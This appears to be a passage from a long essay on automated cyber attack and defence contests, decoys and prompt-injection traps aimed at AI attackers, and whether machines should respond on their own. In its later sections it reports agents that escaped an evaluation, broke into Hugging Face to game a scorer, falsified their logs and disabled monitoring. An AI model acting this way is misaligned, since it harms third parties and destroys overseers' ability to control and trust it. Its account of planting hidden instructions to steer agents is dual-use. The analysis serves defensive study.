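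In *ZERO-APT* (2026), an attacker and a defender take turns for a maximum of 8 to 12 rounds, depending on the scenario. After each round, a third agent decides who won. Taking turns allows a longer exchange, but the result depends on how well a model judges it.

In *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026), only the defence adapted. The attacker was a script that ran once before each defensive change and again, unaltered, afterwards, which made it easier to tell what the change achieved. The defenders ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and faced four attacks, including ransomware and data theft, on three emulated company networks. One agent proposed a change, a second wrote the commands for the network's equipment, and a third criticised them.

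Of 583 changes by this team, 46.7 per cent both disrupted the attack and kept the network connected. When a single agent did all three jobs, 10.7 per cent of its changes did both. Frydman and colleagues also kept successful changes in place and added more, and the benefit levelled off after about four changes. By then, the share of attack steps that succeeded had fallen by around 52 percentage points.

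The definition of success is again fairly loose, since a change counts if it lowers the share of successful attack steps at all, even if the attack still reaches its goal. The connectivity test sends one signal to another machine and makes one web request, so it would miss most damage to people's work. The most successful kind of change, with a success rate of 82 per cent, stopped particular accounts from running programs that the attack used, but an adaptive attacker could often switch to a different program. Some changes failed even against the script because it had an equivalent program available, and Frydman and colleagues make no claim about attackers that adapt.

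Success depended heavily on the kind of change. Rules for filtering network traffic worked in only 5.8 per cent of attempts. The rules often looked correct as written, but the agents had put them at the wrong point in the network or after a rule that already let the traffic through.

### CyberArena, October 2026

*网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a much larger contest called CyberArena. Researchers from several institutions, including the University of California, Berkeley, entered 12 language models, each with its own agent software, and ran 466 valid matches. In each match, two agents attacked and defended at the same time over three 20-minute rounds. New flags appeared each round, but patches stayed in place, so an attacker had to find another way in once a flaw was repaired.

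The score gives equal weight to the rounds in which an agent captured a flag, the rounds in which it kept its own, and the availability of its service. Separate checks test whether each service does what it is supposed to do, so an agent that blocks all traffic loses points. A middling score is weak evidence of skill, because an agent that did nothing would still normally collect the points for availability and for any round in which its opponent failed to capture its flag.

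OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 78.6 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 73.8 and GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, with 68.5. The order of the first two is uncertain. Opus 5 won a slightly larger share of its matches, 86 per cent against 83, and against Sol it won three, lost two and drew three. No other entrant won more than 59 per cent.

In this contest, agents captured flags less often when they faced an opponent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 could all solve 30 of the 40 tasks when nobody was defending. In the third round of a match, they captured flags on those same tasks 52, 37 and 35 per cent of the time respectively. Better defence probably explains most of the drop, since patches accumulate over the rounds. Some may come from the agents having to look after their own services while attacking.

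The leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, stood out for its speed. In the first round, it typically installed its first patch after 2.3 minutes, while the other models typically took between 3.9 and 12.3 minutes. When it lost a flag in one round, it lost another in the next 44 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 62 per cent for the others.

The delay mattered in one match between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol captured a flag after 0.7 minutes and patched its own service half a minute later. It tested the patch with its own exploit, then fixed a similar flaw. Opus 4.8 did a more thorough analysis and found the same flaw and two variants, but it waited to apply its repairs until all three were ready, in minute 18.9. By then it had lost the flag. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored in the next two rounds, despite the repairs.

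In other matches, the agents responded to each other. One patch stopped an attacker from repeating an attack, but another attacker found a way around a patch. One defender wrote its own program to inspect incoming traffic. These matches are better evidence that both sides adapt than the Battlegrounds extracts are. With more matches of this length, researchers could measure how often attackers recover after a patch, but three rounds are too few to tell whether such an exchange would stabilize.

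All of these results predate the strongest current models. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.0 Flash are well behind the models that led CyberArena, as are the models in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, whose 20-minute matches set a security model called alias1 against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. CyberArena's leaders are no longer the newest models either. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult test network yet built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The break-in rates from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what attackers can now do. It is harder to estimate how much less effective the newer models' attacks would be against an equally capable defender, and the best available guide is the drop that CyberArena measured in older models.

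## Traps and false weaknesses aimed at the opposing machine

A machine has to run its opponent's program to find a way round a patch, and it has to read the target's responses to plan a break-in. The opponent can design the program or the responses to waste the machine's time, crash its tools or lead it to attack something harmless. Several machines in the 2016 final set such traps for each other, and researchers have built similar ones for language-model attackers since 2024.

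### Patches that resisted study

Mechanical Phish stood to gain from interfering with its rivals' analysis because its generic patches often left the flaw in the program and only made the existing attack fail. A rival that downloaded a patch and worked out what had changed might be able to exploit the flaw again.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues describe how Mechanical Phish slightly corrupted its patched files so that the contest's operating system still ran them but two standard analysis tools could not examine them. It also added code that froze a common emulator, and with it the organisers' display. A rival using that emulator to search for flaws would have lost it partway through the job, but Shoshitaishvili and colleagues mention no effect on anything besides the display.

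Mechanical Phish also put a real backdoor in its patches so that it could easily break into the copy of any rival that submitted one of them as its own. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues don't report that any rival fell for this. The backdoor also put Mechanical Phish at risk, because it was running the same patched programs. A rival that found the backdoor, and any secret needed to open it, could have used it first.

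Team Shellphish feared similar traps, so its quick analysis of rivals' patches only adjusted attacks for addresses that a patch had moved. A trap set by another machine shows that several rivals analyzed patches more deeply. If every team had been as cautious as Shellphish, consensus evaluation would have defeated only the crudest patches.

### A false flaw in Rubeus's patches

That machine was Rubeus, which the University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page lists as an entry from the defence company Raytheon. Its builders explained the trap in *A Honeybug for Automated Cyber Reasoning Systems*. Thompson (2018), one of the contest's organisers, then studied how it affected the game, in *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event*. *Hacking Without Humans*, a set of slides by four students (张, 曹 and colleagues, 2018), summarises both articles.

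The honeybug was a deliberate overflow that an attacker could exploit with just 12 bytes of input, but no input could reach it on the referee's server. When a patched program started, it read the processor's identifying information. This was always the same on DARPA's system, so a team could record it during the practice sessions. If the information matched, the program ran normally. A mismatch suggested that the program was running inside a rival's analysis tools, and it then exposed the overflow, ahead of the patch's real defences.

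A rival would easily find the overflow, build an attack and test it successfully on its own copy of the program, but the same attack would fail on the referee's server. The builders relied on their opponents being fully automatic, since a person might have noticed the processor check, understood its purpose and removed it.

Rubeus replaced 32 services, and 28 of them contained the honeybug in at least one round. According to 张 and colleagues, only one rival avoided it completely. Two others gave up good attacks to pursue it. Mayhem attacked it repeatedly but never scored against a program that contained it. Five machines therefore seem to have built attacks by running a rival's patched programs, so they studied each other's patches much more than Team Shellphish realised.

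The game logs record that an attack failed but not which flaw it tried to exploit, so Thompson had to rerun the attacks to identify those aimed at the honeybug. Some failures in the 2016 data were competent attacks on a flaw that the target did not have. Anyone who judges the machines' attacking skill by the logs will underrate some of them.

It is doubtful whether the trap helped Rubeus overall. The code that steered a program towards or away from the honeybug apparently had a fault, and it crashed Rubeus's services many times. Rubeus also resubmitted several services only to change that steering, with no added defence, and each replacement took the service out of play for a round. Rivals still broke into 15 of its programs, about the average for the seven machines. Rubeus finished 2,693 points behind third place, and losing one program for 14 rounds would explain that gap.

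According to Price and colleagues, a different team's attacks put an endless loop into the programs they broke into, which slowed the victim's services and could also lower its availability score. Such an attack could also mislead a machine that withdraws its patches when its programs slow down, as Mechanical Phish did.

Researchers have since automated the production of false flaws. In one project, they took real software, such as the web server nginx, and added thousands of bugs that look exploitable but are not. The added bugs did not harm the software's functions.

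### Instructions hidden in a decoy

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent will read. It is usually used to attack agents, but Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) used it for defence in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*. Their system, Mantis, sets up a decoy beside the real services, such as a file server that accepts anonymous visitors. When an agent breaks into the decoy, Mantis adds instructions to the reply, formatted so that a person at a terminal would not see them.

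Mantis responds only after a break-in because an innocent visitor is unlikely to exploit a flaw. Pasquini and colleagues also found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress and seemed close to success.

Mantis's instructions to the attacking agent have one of two aims. The milder is to send the agent into a fake file system that creates new folders whenever the agent opens one. In tests, the agents kept going deeper and never turned back. Mantis can also list thousands of folders at each step, which raises the attacker's costs because the attacker pays for all the text its model reads. The more aggressive aim is to make the agent run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's computer.

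Pasquini and colleagues tested three attacking agents, running mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three very easy practice machines. Easy machines are the hardest test for Mantis because an agent may take over the real machine before it tries the decoy. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in 134 of 150 attacks. With Mantis, they succeeded in under 3 per cent, and Mantis had its intended effect in about 95 per cent. Mantis failed mostly when an agent made mistakes in attacking the decoy and moved on to the real service.

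These attackers had no warning of the trap. Pasquini and colleagues expect that attackers who know about Mantis will filter out its instructions or tell their agents to avoid its decoys. Attackers could also isolate the agent's computer, so that the defender gains little by taking it over.

### Whether newer models resist

*Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist hidden instructions, so Mantis's success rate is probably out of date. But in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), agents that shared notes while searching for effective instructions succeeded even against the most robust models. A defender may get only one chance with a given intruder, but could run such a search beforehand on the models intruders are likely to use.

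Other traps need no hidden instructions. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky) describes traps that exploit weaknesses such as a model's limited memory, using planted data that reveals an agent's presence and loops that keep the agent busy. According to *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), this approach protected all eleven machines it was tested on, and most of its techniques did not use prompt injection.

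According to SecurityBrief Asia, Tracebit (2026), a company that sells decoys, hides a short text called a "context bomb" inside a fake secret. The text is meant to trigger an attacking model's safety rules and make it stop. Tracebit tested five models in 152 attacks on a cloud network, and the strongest model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Better safety training might make a model more vulnerable to this trap, and an attacker could avoid it by using an open model without such training. An intruder could presumably also leave the same text in a log, where it might stop the agent defending the network.

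Researchers have also tested decoys meant only to keep an agent occupied. *Perry* (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the attacker. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a web application with a real flaw and a decoy that adjusts its replies to the agent's previous steps.

| Defence | Attacker | Attacker's success | Without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | Three agents on 2024 models | Captured the flag | 89% | Under 3% |
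| Decoys in *Perry* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Stole data | 2 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Context bomb | Five models, including Opus 4.8 | Gained administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| *AgentTrap* | Eight agents | Exploited the real flaw | 95.8% | 79.2% |

The context bomb is the best evidence here that newer models remain vulnerable. Across all five models, it cut the share of attacks that completed at least one attack path from 91 to 15 per cent. But it works by making a model refuse to continue, so this result does not show whether these models would recognise a decoy.

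The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In *Perry*, a difference between 2 in 10 and 0 in 30 would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. That paper's stronger evidence is that the model spent about 90 per cent of its commands on decoys. The *AgentTrap* percentages would fit 23 and 19 successes in 24 attacks, which would make the benefit a difference of four attacks. *Optional Traps* (2026) adds that few studies compare deception with a network that has the same protections but no decoys, so other defences may explain some of the benefit.

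### Attackers that expect a trap

An attacker that recognises a decoy may attack it anyway. The security company Horizon3.ai compared 21 models with 47 human attackers in its white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), which counts 10,962 decisions by the models. Each model looked at snapshots of systems, such as file listings, and marked which lines were worth attacking and which looked like traps. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that the models took the bait about 78 per cent of the time and the humans about 37 per cent. The models went ahead in about 73 per cent of cases where their own reasoning had already flagged something as suspicious.

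The models also picked out 77 per cent of the real weaknesses, compared with 44 per cent for the humans. They chose traps and real weaknesses at almost the same rate, which suggests that they marked nearly anything that looked useful. Choosing a trap had little consequence in this test, because each model gave a single answer and never had to carry out an attack. On a real network, touching a decoy can set off an alarm. A decoy may therefore be a good way to detect an attacker that tries everything, even if it is a poor distraction.

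Cordeiro and colleagues gave their attacking agent a list of known signs of decoys, along with a rule for interpreting them. The share of decoys it identified rose from 19 to 97 per cent, and it mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7 per cent of the time. The agent collected nearly the same evidence with and without the list, so the difference came from how it interpreted that evidence. But the decoys were popular open-source ones whose signs researchers had already published. The test shows that an agent can apply such a list, which is easier than recognising an unfamiliar decoy.

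A vague warning can instead hinder the attacker. hrbrmstr cites an experiment by the company behind the context bomb, in which telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success, including that of Claude Opus 4.7. An earlier study of 130 professional human attackers found something similar. Perhaps an attacker given a general warning has reason to doubt everything it sees, while one given a precise list can ignore the decoys. The Horizon3.ai study did not find that warnings helped defenders, and nobody has yet explained why the results differ.

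An attacker that has identified a decoy can also use it to mislead the defender. Cordeiro and colleagues disabled one decoy while basic checks still showed it as running, and changed the information another gave out. A defender relying on the disabled decoy would see no activity and might conclude that no attacker was present.

This kind of deception makes it hard for either side to estimate the other's abilities. Bao and colleagues' model of attacking and patching assumed that both players knew each other's abilities. In the 2016 final, a rival that saw Mayhem repeatedly fail against Rubeus could have concluded that Mayhem had no working attack, when Mayhem was attacking the honeybug. A machine that plans from such observations may attack an opponent it should leave alone, or hold back from one it could safely attack.

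### Defences that reach the attacker's computer

A trap can also do damage on the attacker's side. The 2016 machines never connected to each other, but they downloaded and ran their rivals' patches, so a patch that froze an emulator would have done so on the rival's own hardware. A language-model agent similarly brings the defender's text into its own system by reading it. *Say Shibboleth* describes a newer defence, BlackSea, that leaves booby-trapped files on a decoy. When these files run on the attacker's machine, the defender can identify the model and software behind the attack.

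Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a defender could use a captured computer to gather intelligence, stop the attack or enter the attacker's network. Entering that network would itself be an attack. If an agent breaks into a decoy, that is good evidence that it is attacking, but it does not show who owns the computer the agent runs on. The owner might be a company whose machine the attacker hijacked, or a security tester with permission to probe the network. In their design, once Mantis has control of the computer, it can alert a person or hand control directly to another automated system.

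## What kept the exchanges contained, and a 2026 test that was not

None of the contests described so far is known to have damaged an outsider's computer. Either automated attackers are easy to contain, or the organisers had given them no way to reach anything outside the contest. Until July 2026, there was no good way to tell from the record which explanation was right.

### What each barrier ruled out

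In the 2016 final, an air gap separated the seven machines from every outside network. According to Communications of the ACM, the only data link across the gap was a robot that changed Blu-ray discs, so an attack could not spread even to the conference's own network. The referee launched every attack, so a machine could not hit an uninvolved system by mistake or retaliate against a rival's hardware. The programs under attack ran nowhere else, so an exploit would have been useless even if it had escaped.

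One unintended effect may still have crossed the gap. Mechanical Phish's patches froze the organisers' display, which presumably received its data on those discs.

Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge had no opponents to attack, so they could not hit the wrong target or provoke retaliation. The organisers also controlled the cloud environment and capped each team's spending. A spending cap limits how long a faulty system can run but does little to limit what it does while running.

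This was also the only contest whose results could have hurt outsiders, because it used real software. An attacker with proof of an unknown flaw in a widely used program could exploit it against anyone running the program before the flaw was fixed. To limit this risk, the organisers planned to release the contest's data only after telling the projects' maintainers about the flaws, according to Carney in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

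In CAGE, an attack changes only a simulator's records, and a defender can't strike back at an attacker or at someone it has mistaken for one.

The language-model matches held since 2025 rely on a weaker barrier. Their agents run real commands that would work just as well on other people's computers, and only the practice network's configuration keeps the agents inside it. OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation relied on the same kind of barrier.

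### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program and capture a flag. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally block such work so it could measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no open internet access and no contact with each other.

Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw involved could not be exploited. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Several hundred agents eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had told them to target it.

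The best figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They report that the evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

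At most a few per cent of all the agents therefore took part. But METR also looked at 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in. In their recorded reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

This timeline comes mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

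| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and shuts the service down |
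| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 10 July | Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
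| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alert on its own network and connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Once the agents could run commands, they gained administrator-level access to several parts of Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It did find that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

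### A check that did not exist

OpenAI (2026) at first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. The agents could already produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about that check.

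METR's explanation has better support. METR had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, whereas OpenAI published its version within two days of linking its agents to the break-in. However, METR relied for much of the reading on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable.

As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on the check. The agents had inferred from the research paper on ExploitGym that the check was active, and they broke into a company to get around it.

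Earlier contests gave competitors little chance to tamper with the scoring. The 2016 machines could not reach the referee's internal systems, and the AI Cyber Challenge threatened to disqualify teams that tampered with its computers. That threat deters people who want a prize, but it does not restrain an agent whose builders have not foreseen the problem.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, because they expected the scorer to read them. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases it saw were small tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Researchers studying the 2016 final can rely on logs that the referee kept, but those studying agents with this much access first have to ask whether the agents could have altered the logs.

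### Who noticed, and who stopped it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the attack. A language model sorted through the company's security alerts, and several signals together revealed the break-in. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that would usually have taken days.

The company first tried commercial models for this analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. Tracebit's "context bomb" deliberately exploits the same kind of safety rule to stop an attacker, but here the rule unintentionally hindered a defender.

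It is less clear whether any automated system fought back. OpenAI said on 21 July that Hugging Face's "security team and agents" detected and stopped the activity. In its own account, Hugging Face mentions AI only for detection and analysis. It says the company closed the entry point, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials, and it thanks its teams for working around the clock. The company has also improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had first run commands on its servers on a Saturday, so the earlier alerts may have been slower at weekends.

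On the published evidence, software attacked, other software raised the alarm, and people defended. OpenAI's network controls blocked at least one attempt to reach the internet, but they were fixed rules, and the agent found another way to reach it. This was not a contest between two automated sides, and it provides no evidence of how one would develop.

The episode is also weak evidence of how fast Hugging Face could have stopped a sustained attack, because the attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, and METR does not know why. The agents that remained had found little about the scorer.

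In its July statement, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity. The August report dates that discovery to 19 July, six days after Hugging Face ended the intrusion. The alert came from later activity, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

### Containment was part of the design

Three of the dangers that the earlier contests had excluded appeared within days. The agents harmed a third party, spread from one company's systems to another's, and attacked a target unrelated to their task. The earlier contests caused no outside harm because of their design, so their record should not count as evidence that automated attackers stay where their operators put them. Even without the air gap, the 2016 machines' record would be weak evidence about later systems, because those machines could not look for a way out.

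Hugging Face did not retaliate. If it had automatically attacked the computers that attacked it, it could have hit a bystander's. The agents relayed part of their activity through a computer that an uninvolved customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and they also used accounts on four other services, one of them as a relay. For at least a week after the first intrusion, Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was involved.

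One incident cannot show how often such escapes happen, but there have been others. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several incidents in the field. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they misused a permission rather than breaking through a barrier. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that models from Anthropic also escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

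### New limits and a lawsuit

OpenAI began disabling ExploitGym on 20 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model that was mainly responsible. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played a smaller part.

A second escape followed on 20 September. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that an agent training on a search task gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, which would help explain the delay. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

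During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", a goal its training does not yet meet. In October the company said it would no longer let frontier models access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

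OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brings these measures together. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Groups of OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers around the research systems. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

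OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central halt system, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and does so automatically if the halt system itself fails. On 27 June, staff had seen the alert and let the evaluation continue, so a faster switch would have made no difference. The automatic stop is probably the more important change, because it does not depend on anyone's decision.

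Both depend on reliable monitoring. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites that admission in the lawsuit he filed against OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance. It also alleges that the company told investigators about over 80 cases in which agents under test escaped its control, and that it had made only 27 of them public. Bonta wants court orders changing the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the state's unfair-competition law. OpenAI replied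 that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's August report gives him some support, since it records the unauthorised internet access in May and the decision in June to let the evaluation continue. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. That may help explain the company's slow response, but it also suggests that warnings were not reaching the people who could have acted on them.

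## Should machines be authorised to respond on their own? The arguments drawn from these cases

Officials and scholars have used the contests to argue both for and against giving machines pre-delegated authority, which is permission to act without a person approving each case. A government or company can grant this permission separately for patching its own software, isolating its own computers, deceiving an intruder, and striking back at the computers behind an attack.

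### Four powers

The powers differ mainly in who suffers from a mistake. A bad patch breaks a service, but the owner can usually put the old version back. Disconnecting or wiping a healthy machine stops people from working. A decoy rarely harms anyone, because ordinary users have little reason to touch it. The exception is a decoy that sends out instructions or files that act on the visitor's computer. A mistaken strike damages a stranger's property, and the striker can't undo it.

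| Power | Where machines used it | What those cases left out |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one's own software | Cyber Grand Challenge, AI Cyber Challenge, matches between language-model agents | Businesses that depended on the programs |
| Isolating one's own machines | CAGE, the defended networks of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Real users, though the fourth CAGE challenge simulated them |
| Deceiving an intruder | CAGE's decoys, Rubeus's honeybug, Mantis and later traps | Intruders with weeks to study the trap |
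| Striking back | Attacks on rivals in 2016 and in language-model matches, Mantis's takeover of attacking computers | The decision whether to retaliate, and doubt about whom to hit |

The contests provide the least evidence about striking back, even though the 2016 machines attacked each other all day. Every machine had permission to attack every rival from the first round, so none had to decide whether an attack justified a reply. Ricochet attacks came closest to retaliation, but they were meant to win points, not to stop or punish an attacker. The AI Cyber Challenge had no opponents, and CAGE's defenders had no means of attack. Mantis took over attackers' computers, but in a laboratory where the researchers ran both sides.

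No contest tested any of these powers when the political stakes were real and a government had to answer for an outage or judge whether another state meant to cause one.

### The argument from speed

CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, the American edition of the 2023 report by Lohn and colleagues, makes the basic case for delegation, which is that an agent loses its speed advantage if it waits for approval at every step. Its example is HermeticWiper, a program that Russia used to make Ukrainian computers unusable on the eve of the February 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed it within hours, but the attackers were already inside the networks, and it was still disabling computers at least a month later. The defenders were evidently better at detecting the attack than at responding to it. But waiting for approval can hardly explain a month of damage, so faster authorisation would probably have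 solved only part of the problem.

The best-known evidence for letting machines respond on their own comes from the 2016 final. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) quotes Mike Walker, who ran the contest, as calling it "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible". Walker compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight, which also didn't go very far. He also described the prototypes' limits, according to the Department of War's *DARPA: Autonomous Bug-Hunting Bots Will Lead to Improved Cybersecurity*. They worked only on a very simple research operating system, used a huge amount of computing power on small example services, and found bugs less complex than real ones.

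Walker's claim holds for patching, and the AI Cyber Challenge has since extended it to real software. But a machine's ability to patch quickly doesn't show that its owner should let it. Shellphish's machine patched nearly everything in 2016 and would have scored slightly more by doing nothing. Walker imagined a future in which a business owner gets a text message saying that the system has found a flaw and written a patch, but didn't say who would decide to install it.

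US Army officials have since made the argument from speed more directly. *US cyber leaders look to AI to augment network activities* (Demarest, 2023) reports that Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, then head of Army Cyber Command, compared automated networks to aircraft that fly and land on autopilot. The comparison leaves out the opponent, who, unlike the weather, can study an automated system to find out what will make it respond.

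In April 2026, the Army invited executives from 14 technology companies to a half-day exercise at the Pentagon. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes the scenario, in which an adversary's AI attacks continuously during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific and adapts faster than human defenders can respond. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, Barrett's successor, concluded that telling people to "patch faster" is "just unrealistic". His staff began developing a "risk acceptance continuum" for when agents may act alone. The CSET report similarly recommended thresholds of trustworthiness that rise with the risk of the decision.

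The exercise was a seminar in which executives offered suggestions and officers asked questions. The organisers assumed that attacks would outpace people, and nobody simulated what would happen if a machine responded on its own. The exercise is good evidence of what officials worry about, but it doesn't show whether delegating the response to machines works.

By August the Army wanted companies to supply agents that respond to attacks alongside a human operator, and perhaps later without one. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, also spoke of agents that deceive intruders, and acknowledged that legal and policy questions remain open. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the Army already has a battlefield software platform designed to isolate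 suspicious software before it spreads.

By October, Army Cyber Command had mapped out an entire network-defence team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). People still supervise the AI. Eubank said that month that the command constantly refines its human oversight of AI (Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*), and TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* reports that commanders decide which operational risks machines can handle. Similarly, Britain's defence programme aspired to "Full Auto" defence, but the concepts ready for use by its final year supported human defenders, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD newsletter* (2025).

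Attacks can move faster than people can approve a response. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, cites a 2025 case in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude compromised several networks at once with little human direction. In one CyberArena match, an attacker captured a flag after 0.7 minutes, before most people could have read and understood an alert.

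But breaking in is only the beginning of most attacks. CSET notes that copying large files takes time and that even automated attackers may go slowly to avoid detection. In one network studied by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker needed about four and a half hours to reach the company's stored credentials, long enough for a person to approve many decisions. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for quick, reversible steps in the first minutes, such as disconnecting one machine until somebody can look at it.

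### What a wrong response costs

CSET gives stopping a service and wiping a user's computer as examples of risky actions, and notes that even human defenders rarely have full freedom to act without approval. A simple comparison shows what the choice depends on. Suppose an alert is real with probability p. If the machine acts immediately, it does needless harm C whenever the alert is false. If it waits for approval, an intruder does harm D during the delay whenever the alert is real. Assuming the person then decides correctly, acting immediately is better when:

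p × D > (1 − p) × C

Suppose approval takes 30 minutes and an intruder does $1,000 of damage a minute, so waiting for approval allows $30,000 of damage. If wrongly isolating a payroll server costs $10,000, the machine should act alone if more than a quarter of such alerts are real. If wrongly isolating a hospital's records system costs $270,000, it should act alone only if more than nine in ten are real. These figures are invented, but they show why a single level of autonomy for a whole network makes little sense.

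They also complicate Pugh's suggestion after the April exercise that the Army might accept more risk from machines in wartime than in peacetime. War probably raises D, because an intruder can do more damage, but it can raise C too. In the fourth CAGE challenge, the penalty for interrupting local work in an operational zone was ten times as large while that zone's mission was active. A commander who gives agents more freedom in a crisis may do so when their mistakes do the most harm.

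An intruder can lower the share of alerts that are real by provoking false ones. If the defending system is authorised to disconnect its own network, the intruder can use false alerts to make it do so. CSET warns that a defensive agent running on the devices it protects would probably be easy to steal and take apart, which would let an attacker practise on a copy. Keeping the agent in a separate data centre protects it better but gives attackers a communication link to interfere with.

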